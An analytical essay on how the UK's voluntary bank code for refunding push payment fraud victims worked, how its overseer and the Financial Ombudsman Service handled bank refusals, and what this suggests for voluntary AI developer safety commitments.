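# How the UK's voluntary bank fraud code became compulsory, and what that shows about voluntary AI commitments

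## Push payment fraud and the voluntary code of 2019

In push payment fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into authorising a bank transfer to an account the criminal controls. Official British papers call it authorised push payment (APP) fraud, or an APP scam. The payment is a "push" because the payer sends the money, whereas in a card payment the seller's bank collects it. Criminals stole £460 million this way in 2023, according to the Lending Standards Board, an industry-backed body that sets standards for banks and lenders. From 28 May 2019 to 7 October 2024, most large UK banks followed a voluntary code for refunding victims, the Contingent Reimbursement Model Code (the Code). Compulsory rules then replaced it, and payment firms now have far fewer grounds for refusing a refund.

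The Code was a form of self-regulation, in which firms in an industry write or adopt rules for themselves with no legal duty to join. The Chartered Trading Standards Institute has managed Britain's scheme for approving consumer codes of this kind since April 2013. Its *Guidance on the Core Criteria for the Consumer Codes Approval Scheme (CCAS)* (2019) has chapters on code content, complaints handling, monitoring and enforcement, which are reasonable things to look for in any voluntary scheme.

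Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also made safety promises that no law required, but the record of how well they have kept them is still short. The Code ran for more than five years, watched by an inspector, an ombudsman and a regulator, so there is unusually full evidence of how firms treated a voluntary commitment once keeping it cost them money.

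### Why the victim had no right to a refund

A homeowner who wants an extension might get a plausible quote from a man with a tidy website, who asks for £10,000 before he starts. The homeowner enters the account number and sort code from the invoice into online banking and confirms the payment. The money arrives within seconds, but no builder turns up, and a week later the website has gone.

Suppose instead that the same man had stolen the homeowner's banking password and sent himself the £10,000. That payment would be unauthorised. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, the bank could refuse a refund for carelessness only by showing that the customer was grossly negligent, as the law firm Foot Anstey noted in a series of articles on the Code. The Financial Conduct Authority, which enforces most of those regulations, interprets gross negligence as "a very significant degree of carelessness".

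The homeowner who authorised the payment had no such protection. A bank's first duty is to carry out its customer's instructions. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6131055*, a decision on a Santander customer's complaint, states that the law therefore starts by holding customers liable for payments they authorise. This applied to the homeowner even though the builder was a fake. Banks could still refund such customers as a gesture of goodwill, and their practice varied.

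Push payment fraud has two main forms. In one, the victim means to pay a genuine supplier but the criminal diverts the money, for instance with a forged invoice. In the other, the money reaches the intended payee, who turns out to be a fraudster. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Authorised push payment scams* (2018) distinguishes both from a dispute with an honest supplier over bad goods or services, which is not fraud. Building work can be hard to classify. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5643142*, a couple sought a refund under the Code of £418,871.09 they had paid to a building company over eleven months, and the company had done some of the work. The fake builder in the example did none, so the £10,000 was clearly lost to fraud.

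### From complaint to code

In September 2016 the consumer group Which? complained to the Payment Systems Regulator, the statutory regulator of Britain's payment networks, that victims of push payment fraud had too little protection. It did so through a super-complaint, a formal complaint that certain consumer bodies may bring to a regulator about harm across a whole market. The regulator responded that December with a programme of work. Much of it fell to the industry, which was to collect proper statistics, agree how banks should respond to a reported scam, and work out what information they could lawfully share.

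By November 2017 the regulator judged that the banks had made good progress on all of this but that refunds were still a gap. It opened a consultation on a "contingent reimbursement model", under which a refund would depend on whether each firm and the customer had met an expected standard of care.

Three payment firms opposed the idea outright. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, and five firms warned that refunds could make customers careless and attract more fraudsters, and that payments might slow down. The regulator replied that a firm holding the fraudster's account had little reason to spend money on stopping the fraud, because the loss fell on another firm's customer, and that making it liable when it fell short would give it a reason. The regulator also argued that customers would stay vigilant if they had to take care to qualify for a refund. Both sides were predicting behaviour,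 and neither had much evidence at that stage.

In February 2018 the Payment Systems Regulator settled on an industry code and had not asked for legal power to impose refunds. In February 2021 it explained that it had favoured industry-led approaches partly because of limits in the Payment Services Regulations, which put a European Union directive into British law. The choice of a voluntary code therefore partly reflected what the law then allowed, not just confidence in the banks.

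In March 2018 the regulator set up a steering group to write the Code, with an independent chair who answered to the regulator. The regulator had promised an equal balance between payment firms and consumer representatives. The attendance list in the APP Scams Steering Group's *Public Summary of Fifteenth meeting 26th February 2019* (2019) has six names on each side, excluding the chair, the secretariat and the observers. Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds Banking Group, RBS, Metro Bank and the Electronic Money Association represented the industry. Which?, Age UK, Victim Support, the anti-poverty charity Toynbee Hall and two independent consumer experts represented consumers. The observers came from the Treasury, the Home Office, the police, National Trading Standards, both financial regulators and the Financial Ombudsman Service, which independently resolves disputes between customers and financial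 firms.

The group published a draft on 28 September 2018 and took comments until 15 November, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Outcome of consultation on the development of a contingent reimbursement model* (2018). Which?'s *APP Scams on draft new reimbursement code* broadly supported the draft, especially the principle that a careful victim should get the money back regardless of the firms' conduct. Atom Bank, a small online bank, agreed with the standards but thought compliance would be hard to measure because they were not prescriptive. Its reply, printed in the APP Scams Steering Group's *Draft Contingent Reimbursement Model Code* (2019), predicted that without legal backing firms would all go their own way "depending on their risk appetite and product base". Atom had its own interests to protect (it complained in the same document that smaller banks had too little say in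 the drafting and would bear higher costs), but its prediction was specific enough to test against later evidence.

The hardest argument was over how much care to demand of customers. The banks wanted the requirement spelled out and the consumer groups wanted it removed, according to BCLP's *Authorised Push Payment Scams* (2019), a law firm briefing. On 26 February 2019 the steering group declared the text final, while noting that members still had to agree the detail of the customer's level of care and how to fund refunds when nobody was at fault. It decided to publish before the guidance for staff applying the Code was finished, despite the recorded dissent of two firms. The final text came out on 28 February, but Foot Anstey found that the drafters added wording on vulnerable customers and shared blame after that date. The Code took effect on 28 May 2019.

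### Who signed, and who watched over it

Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide and RBS were among the first payment firms to sign the Code, and Santander also signed. Finextra's *APP reimbursement code extended to wider range of institutions, CoP mandated*, a trade-press report on changes to the Code in 2022, counted nine signatories and called them the country's biggest financial institutions.

Some well-known banks did not sign the Code. In June 2020, Baroness Wheatcroft asked in the House of Lords whether such banks should have to make this crystal clear to customers. The minister replied that some of them believed they already went further than the Code by a slightly different route (Parallel Parliament, *Baroness Wheatcroft*, 2020). Her question was a good one, since a person choosing a current account had little reason to know that the Code existed.

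The Lending Standards Board took over the Code from the steering group on 1 July 2019. It kept the register of signatories, inspected them and amended the text. Its *Review of the CRM Code for Authorised Push Payment (APP) scams* describes it as the main self-regulatory body for banking and lending, but it had no statutory power over a bank that chose not to sign. The Payment Systems Regulator had statutory powers, but it monitored the Code's effect on the amount of fraud and left its administration to the Board. Customers who disagreed with a bank's refusal to reimburse them could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decided what was fair and reasonable in each case and took the Code into account.

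Signing was voluntary, but banks were under some pressure to join. In May 2019 BCLP advised its clients to think carefully before staying out. The ombudsmen were likely to weigh the Code in complaints, the Financial Conduct Authority expected signatories to apply it consistently, and the Payment Systems Regulator had not ruled out legislation if too few firms joined.

### The text of the Code

The Code covered transfers between sterling accounts in the UK through Faster Payments, the near-instant system that most people use, or CHAPS, which handles large sums on the same day. The payer had to be a consumer, a business with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover, or a charity with an income under £1 million a year. Responsibility stopped at the first account that received the money, so if the fraudster moved it on, the next bank owed the victim nothing under the Code.

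The code had two operative parts, standards for firms (the SF clauses) and rules on reimbursement (the R clauses). SF1 covered the sending firm, which holds the victim's account. Foot Anstey's *The contingent reimbursement model* describes the sending firm's duties. Under SF1(1), it had to take "appropriate action" to identify higher-risk customers and payments, by analysing transaction and behaviour data and training staff. Under SF1(2), it had to give scam warnings effective enough for it to rely on later if a customer ignored them. Under SF1(5), if it had "sufficient concern" about a payment, it had to hold the payment back, try to reach the customer and tell the receiving firm.

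Clause SF1(3) of the Code concerned Confirmation of Payee, a check that tells payers whether the account details they typed match the real account holder. The clause had no start date for years. According to Ashurst's *Changes to the Contingent Reimbursement Model Code*, it took effect on 28 April 2023, nearly four years after the Code began.

SF2 required the receiving firm, where the fraudster banks, to take reasonable steps to stop criminals opening accounts, to detect accounts receiving stolen money, and to freeze and return any stolen money it found. Foot Anstey thought this was the scheme's most notable new feature, because for the first time a receiving firm's lapse could lead directly to compensation for the victim, who was not its customer. A firm that missed any of these standards "may be responsible" for the cost of the refund.

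The refund itself rested on two clauses. R1 set the default: subject to R2, "Firms should reimburse the Customer". R2 held the exceptions. A firm "may choose not to reimburse" if it could establish one of five things:

- (a) The customer ignored an effective warning, given when adding or changing a payee or just before the payment.
- (b) The customer did not act on a clear mismatch from Confirmation of Payee, and acting on it would have prevented the fraud.
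- (c) The customer paid "without a reasonable basis for believing" that the payee was the intended person, that the goods or services were genuine, or that the other party was legitimate.
- (d) A small business or charity did not follow its own procedures for approving payments, and those procedures would have prevented the fraud.
- (e) The customer was grossly negligent.

This clause favoured the customer in three ways. The firm bore the burden of proof, and an ombudsman held HSBC to it in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5874728*. The firm also had to consider whether the customer's lapse made any material difference, so a warning that would have changed nothing was a poor ground for refusal. A firm could use ground (a) only if its own warning met the standard in SF1(2).

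Ground (c), by contrast, was much wider than gross negligence and depended on "all the circumstances at the time of the payment", including the character of the customer and the sophistication of the scam. It also seems to have been added late. TLT's *Draft contingent reimbursement model code 5 key points to note*, a law firm's summary of the September 2018 draft, lists six grounds, and a reasonable basis for belief is not among them. The draft instead mentioned customers who recklessly shared their security details or were not open and honest in their dealings. The final text dropped reckless sharing as a separate ground. It moved honesty to R2(2)(b), under which the firm considered whether the customer had behaved "dishonestly or obstructively" while it assessed the claim. A critical blog post on Finextra reproduced the wording. In exchange, the banks got a general test of whether the customer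 had acted sensibly, with no finished guidance on how to apply it.

The Code's wording also left firms discretion, since they "should" reimburse and "may choose" not to. A firm that had established ground (c) could still pay, and R2 gave no guidance on when it should. Two signatories could therefore follow the Code in good faith on the same facts, with one refunding the customer in full and the other refusing. Inspectors soon found that firms did read R2 very unevenly. The Board's own leaflet for the public, *CRM Code information for customers*, said that the Code "does not guarantee" everyone their money back.

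Firms were to refund customers whose circumstances made it unreasonable to expect them to protect themselves from that scam, even where one of the five grounds for refusing a refund applied. The code assumed that anyone can be vulnerable at some time, so firms had to consider the customer's personal circumstances, their skill in dealing with financial services and the effect of the loss. Foot Anstey predicted that nearly every claimant would say they were vulnerable.

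The sending firm had 15 business days to decide whether to reimburse the customer, or up to 35 in exceptional cases, though the Code did not define "exceptional". It was not supposed to make the customer wait while the two firms argued over who would pay, so it often had to reimburse the customer before that was settled.

### A £10,000 claim, inside the Code and outside it

Suppose the homeowner reports the fraud to a bank that has signed the code. The payment is in scope because a consumer made it by Faster Payment between two sterling accounts in the UK. If the homeowner shows no sign of vulnerability, the bank's fraud team has to assess the conduct of its own bank, the other bank and the homeowner.

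The app showed a message about scams when the homeowner added the new payee. If the same general message appears before every payment, the bank will struggle to argue that it was an effective warning. To judge whether the homeowner had a reasonable basis for believing the builder was genuine, the team might ask whether they had a written quote, looked for reviews, or noticed that the price was far too low. A careful person and a trusting one might have done much the same things, and the answer could easily depend on which staff member handles the case. The bank should also ask whether paying £10,000 to a new payee was out of character for this account and should have prompted a phone call. The other bank has to explain how the fake builder was able to open his account.

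What follows depends on who fell short. The Code did not measure degrees of fault, so a small breach counted for as much as a gross one. Applied to the £10,000, the shares that BCLP and Foot Anstey set out give these results:

| Who fell short of the Code's standards | The homeowner receives | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (a no-blame case) | £10,000 | A shared no-blame fund |
| One of the two firms | £10,000 | That firm |
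| Both firms | £10,000 | £5,000 each |
| The homeowner and one firm | £5,000 | That firm |
| The homeowner and both firms | £6,600 | £3,300 each |
| Only the homeowner | Nothing, unless the bank chooses to pay | The homeowner |

Had the homeowner been vulnerable, the figure in the middle column would have been £10,000 in every row. A careless customer got more money back when both banks had failed than when only one had, because each party at fault carried an equal share. The refund in the first row depended on long-term funding that the industry had not yet found. A few of the large signatories had paid into a temporary fund meant to last until the end of 2019, and from 2021 the Board's *Updates to the CRM Code published by the LSB* made clear that firms could pay for their own no-blame cases.

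If the fake builder's bank had not signed the Code, the homeowner's bank had to use its best endeavours to persuade it to contribute. If that failed, the homeowner's bank had to refund the homeowner in full and reclaim the cost from the no-blame fund. Foot Anstey could not see why a bank outside the Code would agree to contribute.

If the homeowner's bank had never signed the Code, R1 would not apply. The claim would start from the ordinary legal position, in which the customer bears the loss because they authorised the payment. The bank would not be bound by the Code's 15-day limit, and it could refuse a refund without establishing any of the Code's listed grounds. This would be true even if the fake builder's bank had signed, because the Code's process started with the sending firm, and BCLP pointed out that the Code had no provision for a sending firm outside it.

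The homeowner could ask for a goodwill payment, and a bank with a generous policy of its own might treat them as well as a signatory would. Otherwise, they could only complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service about their own bank or, under rules in force since January 2019, about the bank that received the money. An ombudsman would consider the law, the regulators' rules and good industry practice at the time, and might conclude that a bank should have stopped the payment. Foot Anstey expected the Code's standards to influence that judgement even for firms that had not signed. But the homeowner would have to bring the complaint and wait for the result without the £10,000.

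## What the code's own overseer found when it inspected the banks

At a bank that had signed the Code, the homeowner's refund depended on how the fraud team read clause R2. The Lending Standards Board was one of very few outsiders to see these teams at work. Between 2019 and 2022 it carried out four inspections of how signatories applied the Code and ran a public consultation on the Code itself. Firms improved in several respects, but the Board kept finding that they asked too much of customers who made claims.

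### How the Board inspected, and what it could do to a firm

The Lending Standards Board's *About the LSB* lists three kinds of oversight: compliance reviews of a whole code or one risky part of it, less formal relationship meetings, and, in years when the Board did no specific work on a firm, the firm's attestation of its own compliance. Nearly all the useful evidence about the Code comes from the reviews, since a firm is unlikely to report that it has been refusing refunds wrongly.

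| Published | What the Board examined | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Refund decisions under R2(1)(c), the "reasonable basis for believing" ground | All firms that had signed at the Code's launch |
| December 2020 | Scam warnings under SF1(2), inspected from August to November 2020 | All nine signatories |
| January 2021 | The Code itself, by consultation | Firms, consumer bodies and others who replied |
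| June 2021 | Progress on the actions required in April 2020 | Firms with actions outstanding from that review |
| September 2022 | Adherence to the Code across the whole payment journey | The nine firms signed up on 1 February 2022 |

After an inspection, the Board sent each firm its own report listing required actions, followed up on those actions and published a summary. In June 2021 its chief executive, Emma Lovell, also wrote to the chief executive of every signatory, and firms had to follow action plans with deadlines.

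The Lending Standards Board had little power to penalise a firm that still fell short. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), the report it issued on closing down, it acknowledged that voluntary regulators "cannot impose fines or sanctions in the same way" as statutory ones. *The Lending Code*, a guide by the accountancy body ACCA, lists "enforcement action for material breaches" among the Board's objectives under an older code on lending. But the Board's announcements about the fraud Code mention only required actions, letters and repeat inspections. The published summaries name no firm, and none of the announcements mentions suspending or expelling one.

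Expulsion would have been an odd punishment, because it would have freed the firm from its duty to refund and left its customers without the protection. Naming a firm would not have had these effects and might have helped people choose a bank, so the anonymity of the Board's summaries is more surprising.

### Refund decisions made by checklist

The April 2020 inspection examined the broadest ground for refusing a refund, that the customer had no reasonable basis for believing the payment was genuine. According to the announcement of the Lending Standards Board's *Review of approach to reimbursement of customers summary report*, all the firms had taken positive steps, and inspectors saw cases where firms had applied the Code properly. The Board wanted firms to improve their refund process, identification of vulnerable customers, warnings and record keeping.

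Kubiak (2020), in *Firms told to improve money transfer scam refund process*, quoted the Board's finding that refund decisions were "often driven by narrower process considerations" when staff should have looked at all the circumstances. Some firms relied heavily on a checklist to apportion blame and declined claims without considering them fully. Staff often asked victims closed questions, which gave them little chance to reveal a vulnerability. Some firms kept no record of why they had refused a refund. Customers often did not learn how the bank had reached its decision, and many had no chance to answer the case against them.

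The homeowner's claim shows how these faults could combine. If the homeowner had been recently bereaved and was not thinking clearly when the builder pressed for payment, the Code might entitle them to a full refund, however little they had checked. But a member of staff who asks only "Did you read reviews of the company?" will hear "no", tick the box and refuse the claim. If nobody records the reason, a colleague reviewing the file later cannot tell that anything went wrong.

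The bank's complaints staff were usually the next to look at a refused claim. The Lending Standards Board's *Culture and the CRM Code* reports that in some instances they "had not been fully trained on the expectations of the Code". Some arrangements were better. Kubiak reported that in some cases staff who held a customer wholly or partly liable had to refer the decision to a team leader before recording it.

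The Board attributed this behaviour largely to habit. It suggested that before the Code some firms might have refunded customers only in exceptional circumstances, and staff now had to start from the opposite presumption. It found no bad financial incentives among the staff who handled claims, but warned that appraising them by the number of claims they closed could do similar damage. These findings are reasonable, but the check on incentives covered only individual staff. The firms themselves saved money on every refusal, an incentive that no bonus scheme would reveal.

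In September 2020 the Lending Standards Board issued *Seeing the whole picture*, its guidance on how to read the clause. Firms could not reject a claim outright because of the type of scam. They had to consider the customer's situation as well as the sophistication of the fraud, and ask open questions. Investigators could also do some of the checking themselves. For example, if a customer said they had paid the same company before, the earlier payments might be visible on the account. The notes should let any colleague understand the decision without reassessing the case. Firms that sent decisions by text message were to consider whether a text had enough room for an explanation.

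One example in the guidance came from outside fraud work. A firm's policy was to take customers at their word when they disclosed a medical condition, but its staff believed they always had to ask for evidence, so the policy alone made the firm look more generous than it was.

### Warnings that customers might never see

Some firms were confident that their existing scam warnings made the risks clear. The Board told them in the September guidance never to base a decision solely on having given a warning. By then, the Financial Ombudsman Service had seen firms refusing refunds because they had given generic warnings, according to the notes of the Payment Systems Regulator's *Authorised Push Payment (APP) scams conference call* (2020).

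The Lending Standards Board's December 2020 inspection, *Review of Effective Warnings provision of the CRM Code*, assessed whether each firm's systems gave it the best chance of producing warnings that would discourage someone from going ahead with a payment. In some instances, firms gave no effective warning at all. Some had no defined programme for checking that their warnings worked as intended, or lacked oversight of them. Inspectors also criticised "arbitrary thresholds", presumably cut-offs that decided which payments triggered a warning. The Board credited firms that used customer feedback to improve their warnings, and it thought all nine firms were committed to making them better. Two months later, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Authorised push payment (APP) scams* (2021) cited the inspection as a sign that the Code was unclear about how firms should apply it.

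The Board was judging systems and controls, not measuring whether warnings stop people paying fraudsters. Which?'s *Lending Standards Board Review*, its reply to the Board's consultation, had already argued that firms should test their warnings, and that a firm unable to show they worked should not be allowed to rely on them to refuse refunds. This would have given banks a strong reason to run the tests. A bank can compare how many customers abandon a suspicious payment under two versions of a warning, but an inspector has no obvious way to tell which works better by looking at the screen.

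### The consultation of 2020 and the Board's reply

The consultation ran from 15 July to 30 September 2020. According to the Lending Standards Board's *Review of the CRM Code*, the consultation covered the problems firms had in adopting the Code, victims' experiences, prevention, and how firms resolved claims.

Which? agreed that signatories were refunding a larger share of victims than before, but thought their decisions were inconsistent. It wanted firms to judge what was reasonable using evidence of how customers actually behave. Fraud teams find it hard to judge what a sensible person would have done, because they know the payment was a fraud and see fraud every day. Which? also wanted regulatory rules to set the refund standards, and noted that the Treasury Select Committee and the banks' trade association agreed. In a research paper that year, Which? argued that oversight by a regulator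 was much more likely to produce fair and consistent outcomes, and could also cover firms that had not signed the code.

The Financial Services Consumer Panel's *Response to the LSB review of the CRM code* (2020) was harsher. The Panel, a statutory body that represents consumers in financial regulation, thought the Code had had little overall impact so far. It said signatories differed widely in how much they refunded and concluded that the Code "has not been enforced effectively". The nine signatories made up less than a third of the direct members of Faster Payments. The Panel wanted firms to refund everyone who had not been grossly negligent, and the firms that held fraudsters' accounts to bear more of the cost. If the industry could not run a code that did this quickly, it said, refunds should become mandatory.

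The Panel's remark about enforcement was fair, but its evidence was indirect. Signatories could have refunded different shares of losses because they applied the Code differently, or because their customers fell for different scams. The Board inspected the banks and found inconsistent decision-making, which is some of the direct evidence the Panel lacked.

In January 2021 the Lending Standards Board accepted that firms applied the Code unevenly. Its main remedy was a new section on governance and oversight, intended to make senior managers responsible for embedding the Code throughout their firms. The Board added the section on 20 April 2021, and it took effect on 14 June. The Board also promised measures of success that covered fraud detection and prevention as well as refunds, and common definitions for the data that signatories collected. Without those definitions, the signatories' early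 figures may not be comparable.

Firms had been slower to sign than the Board expected, and it promised to work out which requirements were hard for some business models to meet. This had very little effect. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Anti-fraud controls and complaint handling in firms*, from 2023, gives the number of signatories as ten.

### "When applied correctly"

Lovell responded to criticism in April 2020 by saying there was strong evidence that the Code was working "when applied correctly", and she used nearly the same words in January and June 2021.

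The claim is probably true but weaker than it sounds, because a firm that applied the Code correctly would refund careful customers more or less by definition. The critics were instead asking whether firms that had volunteered would apply it correctly when doing so cost them money, and whether anyone could make them. It was also not always clear what applying it correctly meant, since R2 allowed opposite decisions on the same facts.

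Still, the Board's answer had some merit. If the code was sound but banks were applying it poorly, the industry might be able to fix the problem without legislation, through training, better records and pressure from senior managers. The next inspection was a reasonable test of that.

### The follow-up of June 2021

The Lending Standards Board's *LSB issues warning to CRM Code signatories* (16 June 2021) reported that firms had not fully addressed any of the four problem areas from the year before. The Board had also found new faults: investigations that overran the Code's time limits, inconsistent information for victims, and "disproportionate responsibility" placed on the customers who claimed. It described the failings as systemic, meaning that they went beyond a few careless firms.

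The law firm Linklaters reported in *Payer beware! Standard of Care or Reasonable Basis for Belief?* that firms had expected customers to have "excessive and unreasonable" knowledge and to make equally demanding checks, which made it difficult to claim successfully. The Board recognised that the pandemic year had been hard, but did not accept it as an excuse for the lack of improvement at some firms.

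The main problem was a confusion between two tests. Under a standard of care, the bank lists things a customer ought to do and refuses the refund if the customer has not done them. The Code instead required the bank to judge whether this customer, facing this scam, had a reasonable basis for belief. In the homeowner's case, a bank applying a standard of care might refuse because they had not looked the builder up on the companies register or asked for references. A bank applying the Code would start with what the homeowner did have, perhaps a written quote, a convincing website and a matching invoice, and consider whether it was reasonable to be taken in and whether the fraudster had manipulated them. The homeowner could therefore get no refund under a standard of care but a full refund under the Code.

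The banks' mistake had some basis. The Payment Systems Regulator's 2017 proposal had rested on a standard of care, and even the Financial Services Consumer Panel, which opposed the banks in this argument, wrote in 2020 that customers had to meet "a reasonable level of care". But misunderstanding became a less convincing explanation after June 2021, by which time the Board had issued a report on this clause to every firm it inspected, held a roundtable and published guidance.

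### Progress by 2022, and one fault that stayed

The last general inspection, the Lending Standards Board's *Review of adherence to the CRM Code published by the LSB* (2022), was more favourable. It found that signatories had sound governance structures and suitably accountable executives, were using transaction data to stop suspicious payments, and had better targeted their online warnings. Some of these improvements matched what the Board had asked for. The governance section had taken effect only two days before the Board published its June 2021 findings, so the 2022 inspection was the first that could show whether the section had helped.

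Firms had made less progress on refund decisions, which cost them money directly, than on their management structures and technology. The Board still found decisions that rested on the customer's failure to meet a "standard of care", an error it had criticised fifteen months earlier, and it had to remind firms that the Code was not binding on customers. It also wanted more protection for people who paid face to face, clearer reasons for decisions and more work on vulnerable customers.

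The Lending Standards Board examined vulnerability again in its *Vulnerability Review Summary Report* (2023), published that March, which covered the Code together with the Board's standards for personal and business lending. In its closing report the Board recalled that firms had often overlooked customers' disclosures of vulnerability or given them no way to disclose it. Firms also tended to concentrate on repayment problems and miss other kinds of vulnerability. Because the review included lending, these findings cannot all be attributed to the fraud teams, but they resemble what inspectors had seen in refund claims three years before.

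### Tighter duties on receiving firms

The inspections of 2020 and June 2021 concerned clauses about the victim and the victim's bank. The Board later turned to the bank where the fraudster held an account. An update to the Code, reported in FF News' *Code Regulator Ramps Up Requirements to Stop Scams*, made that bank's duties under SF2 more specific. Signatories had to do more to identify new and existing accounts that criminals were likely to use, and by December 2023 they had to be monitoring incoming payments for signs of fraud.

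Monitoring of this kind can stop money before it moves on. If a new account that normally receives small sums gets £10,000 from a stranger, the receiving firm can hold the funds while it asks questions. The homeowner's bank cannot see that account. The Panel had called for more pressure on receiving firms in September 2020. The deadline fell more than four years after the Code began and about ten months before the compulsory rules replaced it. It applied only to signatories, so a fraudster could avoid it by using a firm that had not signed.

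The Board announced the change while the Payment Systems Regulator was consulting on compulsory refunds. Lovell supported more refunds but worried that prevention would lose priority. Her concern was that victims still suffer even if they are refunded, and the criminal still keeps the money. She urged firms to keep signing up to the Code.

### How far to trust the inspections

The inspections are the best available evidence of how banks made these decisions. Refund figures show how much firms paid, and complaints show what happened to people persistent enough to complain, but inspectors could find a missing note, a leading question or an untrained complaints team. The ombudsman service, working separately and from individual complaints, told the Payment Systems Regulator in 2020 that some firms expected customers to be more cautious or know more about scams than was reasonable, the same fault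 the inspectors found.

The published findings are much less useful for judging how common the faults were. When the Lending Standards Board last reviewed its business lending standards, it reported 102 areas of non-compliance, an average of 6.4 per firm. Its announcements about the Code contain no comparable count. Readers cannot tell whether the systemic failings of 2021 affected one claim in twenty or half of them, or which banks did best and worst. In *Mind the Gap*, the Board itself advised future overseers to hold firms "visibly accountable" and warned that a scheme that communicates only selectively will lose credibility.

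That report also makes the Board's final case for the Code. It states that victims got their money back in 73% of cases under the Code and 28% outside it, but elsewhere it gives 73% as the share of losses refunded, which is a different measure, and it gives no year for either. It also states that average losses outside the Code were almost four times those inside it. Some of that gap must arise because the Code excluded larger businesses and payments abroad, where the sums are likely to be bigger. A more persuasive point is that the Code covered more than 90% of cases but only a minority of those that led to a complaint to the ombudsman.

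Registered firms paid fees to the Board, and the compliance team that inspected them also advised them and managed the Board's relationship with them. In its annual report for 2015–16, the Lending Standards Board (2016) listed among its objectives adding value for those firms and showing that self-regulation was "a realistic alternative to statutory regulation". Those aims gave it reasons to be lenient, and especially to avoid finding systemic failings, which makes its criticisms more believable and its praise somewhat less so.

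The Board depended on firms that were free to leave. In 2024 and 2025 the largest high-street banks withdrew from its business lending standards, arguing that the Financial Conduct Authority's new Consumer Duty made them unnecessary. The Board replied that the Duty was not designed for business lending. Smaller lenders then found it harder to justify staying, and the Board closed on 31 October 2025.

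## What the ombudsman and the courts decided in individual cases

The Lending Standards Board could tell a bank that it was refusing refunds too readily, but it could not order the bank to pay a particular customer. The Financial Ombudsman Service could, so although the Code was voluntary, customers who complained could get a legally binding decision. The courts offered these customers much less, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023).

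### From a bank's refusal to a binding decision

Suppose a bank refuses to refund the homeowner's £10,000 because the homeowner never read reviews of the builder. The homeowner must first complain to the bank. If that fails, they can go to the ombudsman service for free, where an investigator reviews both sides' evidence and proposes an outcome. If either side objects, an ombudsman makes a final decision, which binds the bank if the customer accepts it. SignalTools' *Financial Ombudsman complaint guide* explains that a customer who rejects the decision can still sue, but the bank cannot.

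This power comes from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which set up the service, so it did not depend on whether a bank had signed the Code. Under the Act, ombudsmen decide what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case", a looser test than a court applies. Even where the law left the loss with the customer, an ombudsman could think it unfair for a bank to sign the Code and then not follow it. The Financial Ombudsman Service described the Code as one of its "relevant considerations". A bank that broke its voluntary promise could therefore end up with a legal duty to pay. No comparable body hears complaints about the safety promises of frontier AI developers.

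Firms have long complained that such a loose test makes decisions hard to predict. In March 2026 the UK government's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026) announced plans to narrow it. If a firm has met the Financial Conduct Authority's rules on some part of a complaint, the ombudsman would have to find that the firm acted fairly on that part. Ombudsmen could still rely on a voluntary code for matters the rules don't cover, but a code stricter than the rules would carry less weight. Some consumer groups doubted that the existing test caused enough trouble to justify the change.

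The service could decide only the complaints it received, one at a time, and nobody else could force a signatory to pay. In December 2022 Chris Hemsley, managing director of the Payment Systems Regulator, told MPs that the regulator did not yet have the powers to act against firms that failed to refund victims (Treasury Sub-Committee on Financial Services Regulations, *Authorised push payment fraud reimbursement scheme*, 2022).

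### How many people complained, and how many won

The early figures in the table come from unpublished ombudsman data reported in Which?'s *Banks still failing fraud victims in three quarters of cases*. They cover all authorised fraud, which is mostly push payment fraud but includes some card payments. The Financial Ombudsman Service published the same complaint totals for 2020/21 and 2021/22, and said it had upheld around three quarters in 2021/22. The 2023/24 figure is an estimate, because Which?'s *Fraud and other banking complaints reach 10 year high* reports 27,312 fraud and scam complaints of all kinds, about half of them concerning push payment fraud. Each percentage is a share of the complaints the service decided in that period, some of which it had received earlier.

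| Period | New complaints | Decided for the customer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to March 2020 | 3,600 | 72% | Which? |
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 7,770 | 73% | Which? |
| April 2021 to March 2022 | 9,370 | 76% | Which? |
| April 2022 to March 2023 | 10,985 | 54% | Financial Ombudsman Service |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | About 13,700 | – | Which? |
| April to June 2024 | 4,752 | 49% under the Code, 36% outside it | Financial Ombudsman Service |
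| July to September 2024 | 4,956 | – | Financial Ombudsman Service |

The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 40% of all complaints in 2020/21, excluding those about payment protection insurance, according to its *Annual complaints data*. That year it upheld 73% of complaints from customers who had been refused a refund for authorised fraud, even though the bank's own complaints staff should already have reviewed each refusal.

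Part of the drop to 54% in 2022/23 came from an increase in complaints about firms outside the Code, which customers were less likely to win. In cases under the Code, the service still upheld about two thirds that year, but by spring 2024 that share had fallen to 49%. Banks may have become fairer, but the complaints may also have become weaker, since professional representatives such as claims management companies were by then submitting about 44% of all fraud and scam complaints. It isn't possible to separate the two explanations from these figures. In its 2022 inspection, the Board still found banks applying the wrong test to customers, so fairer treatment probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

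### What a 73% overturn rate measures

Only a small minority of victims took their case to the ombudsman. HSF Kramer's *The cost of doing the right thing* (2023), a law firm's commentary, compares 207,372 cases of push payment fraud in 2022 with 10,985 complaints to the ombudsman in 2022/23, or about one complaint for every nineteen frauds. Many of the other victims had no reason to complain because their bank had refunded them. But according to Which?, banks found customers at least partly responsible in 77% of the cases they assessed in the Code's first 14 months, so many victims did have a refusal to complain about.

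Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of the customers go to the ombudsman, and 73 win. Nobody has checked the other 900 refusals, so the bank could have been wrong in anywhere from 7.3% to 97.3% of the 1,000 cases. Headlines that banks wrongly refused most victims relied on the assumption that the unchecked refusals were like those the ombudsman reviewed.

The complaints that reached the ombudsman were probably not representative of all the banks' decisions. People who are sure they were careful are more likely to pursue a complaint, which would push the overturn rate above the true error rate. The Chief Ombudsman, Abby Thomas, told MPs that higher-value frauds were more likely to reach the service, possibly because victims pursued them harder. On the other hand, confused or ashamed customers may have had the best claims under the Code's vulnerability rule and been the least able to press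 them. In a survey by Which?, only 19% of fraud victims had gone to the ombudsman, and 32% said they hadn't gone because they had never heard of it.

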